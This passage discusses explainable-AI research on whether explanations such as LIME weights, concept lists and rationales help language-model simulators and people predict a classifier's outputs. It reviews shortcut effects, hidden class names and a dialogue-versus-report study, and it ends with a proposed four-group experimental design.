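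Researchers compared prompts containing one of three kinds of explanation with matching prompts that had none. Concept explanations describe what the classifier has learned as lists of related words, and state how strongly each list counts for or against a class. The other two kinds were LIME's word weights and rationales, which are short justifications written by a small language model. Concepts generally raised simulation accuracy by 1 to 3 points. LIME's weights gave one simulator a small but statistically significant gain, and rationales didn't reliably help any simulator. The weakest simulator did worse with explanations.

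The baseline is more surprising than the gains. With only a description of the task and the names of the classes, and no examples or outputs, simulators scored above 0.7 on several datasets. Always giving the true label would score only 0.5 on these balanced texts. To reach 0.7, a simulator must also match some of the classifier's mistakes. Even if it matches every correct output,

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (share of mistakes matched) = 0.7

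so it has to match at least 40% of the mistakes of a classifier it has never observed.

This is probably because many of the classifier's mistakes are easy to make. A physician's biography that reads like a surgeon's can mislead a classifier and a language model in the same way, and some of the "true" labels may be wrong. Balancing by model correctness makes guessing useless only if the guesser's mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's.

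This applies to people too. Suppose a student who pays no attention to the classifier judges 95% of the reviews correctly where the classifier is right, but only 70% where it is wrong, because those reviews are harder. On a balanced test she matches the classifier on

0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 30% = 62.5%

of the reviews. The two percentages are invented, but the result is almost exactly what Hase and Bansal's students averaged on film reviews before they saw explanations. That average therefore doesn't prove that the students had learned anything from the example outputs.

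Poché and colleagues propose what they call the shortcut hypothesis, that simulators mostly solve the task directly and explanations change few of their answers. Several of their results support this. Predictions from different kinds of prompt, including the one with only class names, agreed 77% to 90% of the time. On a set of long film reviews, simulators given only the class names matched the true label more than 90% of the time, but matched the classifier only about half the time. Telling simulators to reproduce the classifier's output, even where they would disagree with it, generally lowered their scores.

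The content of the explanations also made surprisingly little difference. For biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described the dentist class with words such as "teeth" and "Dentistry". Another method's main entry for dentists was a list of academic words, such as "Scholarship" and "Professor", that counted against the class. Simulators had a mean score of 0.712 with both methods.

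Explanations helped most on texts whose labels are easy to confuse, such as anger, annoyance and neutral. Simulators scored lower on these texts without explanations, which left more room for a gain. Poché and colleagues take this as support for the shortcut hypothesis. It also fits the furniture experiment, where people had no prior answer and the gain was large. But the results don't show that simulators disregarded the explanations on easier tasks, where the explanations may have had nothing to add.

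One remedy is to hide the class names, so that the simulator can't answer the task without first learning what the classes are. Poché and colleagues tested this by replacing the names with labels such as "Class_1". They also added a deliberately useless explanation that named the original class as the only concept, such as "surgeon" for a biography in Class_0. This describes nothing about how the classifier works, but it beat every real method, scoring 13.8 points above no explanation and 2.2 points above the best concept method. With the class names visible, it had made a difference of 0.2 points.

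Here the explanations revealed what the labels meant, so the simulator could again answer the task itself. Removing the class names from the explanations wouldn't prevent this, since "operating theatre" also reveals the surgeon. Human studies with neutral labels, such as "Type 1" and "Type 2" in Rawshan and colleagues' interviews, face the same risk if the words in the explanation reveal the subject. A large gain with hidden class names may therefore mean only that participants worked out which class was which.

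There are good reasons to doubt that the simulators' small gains carry over to people. The simulators were fairly small language models that answered without reasoning step by step, and they had almost certainly seen these public datasets or very similar texts in training. Poché and colleagues say their findings may not hold even for larger language models. People also seem more willing than the simulators to give up their own answers. Workers in the 2018 study more than doubled their accuracy on exact answers after 50 rounds of feedback, whereas adding 20 example outputs to the prompts changed the simulators' scores very little. However, the tasks were very different, and most of the photographs gave those workers no sensible answer of their own to hold on to. No one has tested whether people who can easily judge a film review stick to their own answers as much as the language models do.

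### Explanations on request

Another way to get people to use explanations is to let them ask for the ones they want. Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues tested this in *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-Based xAI Systems* (xAI stands for explainable AI), with 200 people recruited online in April 2024. Participants learned about a classifier of income records from the same dataset that Hase and Bansal used. One group read a report with every explanation at once. The other clicked on questions in a chat window, such as "Which attributes have the biggest impact?", and received the same explanations one at a time. The explanations included LIME weights, anchors, changes that would flip the output, and the effect of changing a single attribute.

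Participants first guessed the income of ten people from their records. They then studied ten other records with explanations, predicting the classifier's output on a slightly changed version of each. Finally, they predicted how the classifier would label the first ten records.

The two groups started about equal, but the dialogue group did better on this final test (p = .004). Mindlin and colleagues report scores adjusted for the difficulty of each record, not a gain in percentage points. Their test statistic implies that a random member of the dialogue group would outscore a random member of the report group about 65% of the time, compared with 50% if the format made no difference. They found no difference between the groups in accuracy during the learning phase, in confidence or in how well people thought they understood the classifier.

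So dialogue did improve people's predictions, but it was compared only with a long report. Both groups saw outputs and explanations, and no group saw outputs alone. The dialogue may have made the explanations more useful, or the report may have been so long that people skimmed it. The test records included equal numbers of high and low earners but weren't balanced by whether the model was correct, so participants who learned more about who earns a high income would also have scored better.

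The analysis also left out 93 of the 200 participants. Some of them had justified their final answers with "Work Life Balance", a random attribute that the explanations always ranked as least important. Excluding them may have removed some people whom the explanations failed to teach, which could favour either group.

One result suggests that the successful participants were learning from outputs. Within the dialogue group, people who asked more questions about single attributes had higher final scores (r = 0.51). Some of those questions returned the attribute's distribution in the data, but others returned what the classifier would output if the attribute changed, for example that a large investment gain would switch the prediction to over $50,000. Participants who asked the second kind were in effect running the classifier on edited records. The correlation doesn't prove that the questions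 caused the higher scores, since motivated people may both ask more and try harder in the test. The best and worst performers both rated the questions about changing one attribute as the least useful.

### Crossing outputs with explanations

A researcher who already has data from a simulation study can check whether participants answered the task themselves by comparing their accuracy when the classifier was right with their accuracy when it was wrong. If people predicted 90% of its correct outputs and 35% of its mistakes, they were probably answering the task themselves. If the two accuracies are similar, they probably weren't, and a high score without explanations more likely came from the example outputs.

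Separating the effect of the outputs from that of the explanations takes a new experiment:

1. Choose a task on which people have no prior answer, such as invented products or records with neutral labels, and check that the explanations don't reveal what the labels mean.
2. Run a pilot in which people see neither outputs nor explanations. On a balanced two-class test they should score about 50%. If they score much higher, choose another task.
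3. Randomly assign participants to four groups, which study the same inputs with nothing added, with the classifier's outputs, with explanations, or with both.
4. Have everyone predict the outputs on the same new inputs, without explanations.
5. Add a fifth group that sees outputs together with explanations taken from other inputs.

If accuracy is near 50%, the study needs at least 780 predictions per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between the gain with outputs and the gain without them. Signed weights often imply the output, so they give the explanations-only group much of the information that the outputs group receives. Researchers can leave out LIME's total and its predicted output, and report how often the remaining weights still point to the right class.

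| Result | Likely reason for a small gain |
|---|---|
| Explanations help people without outputs, but not people with them | The outputs already teach the same thing |
| Explanations help only people who also see outputs | People need outputs to learn what an explanation means, and may have had too few |
| Explanations help neither group, and mismatched ones do no harm | People ignore the explanations or can't turn them into predictions |
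| Explanations help neither group, but mismatched ones lower accuracy | People use the explanations, which contain little beyond what they already know |

In the first case, the explanation may still help users who see few outputs, or who need to predict the classifier's output on rare kinds of input that a handful of examples won't include. Repeating the experiment with four examples instead of 16 would show whether the gain returns.
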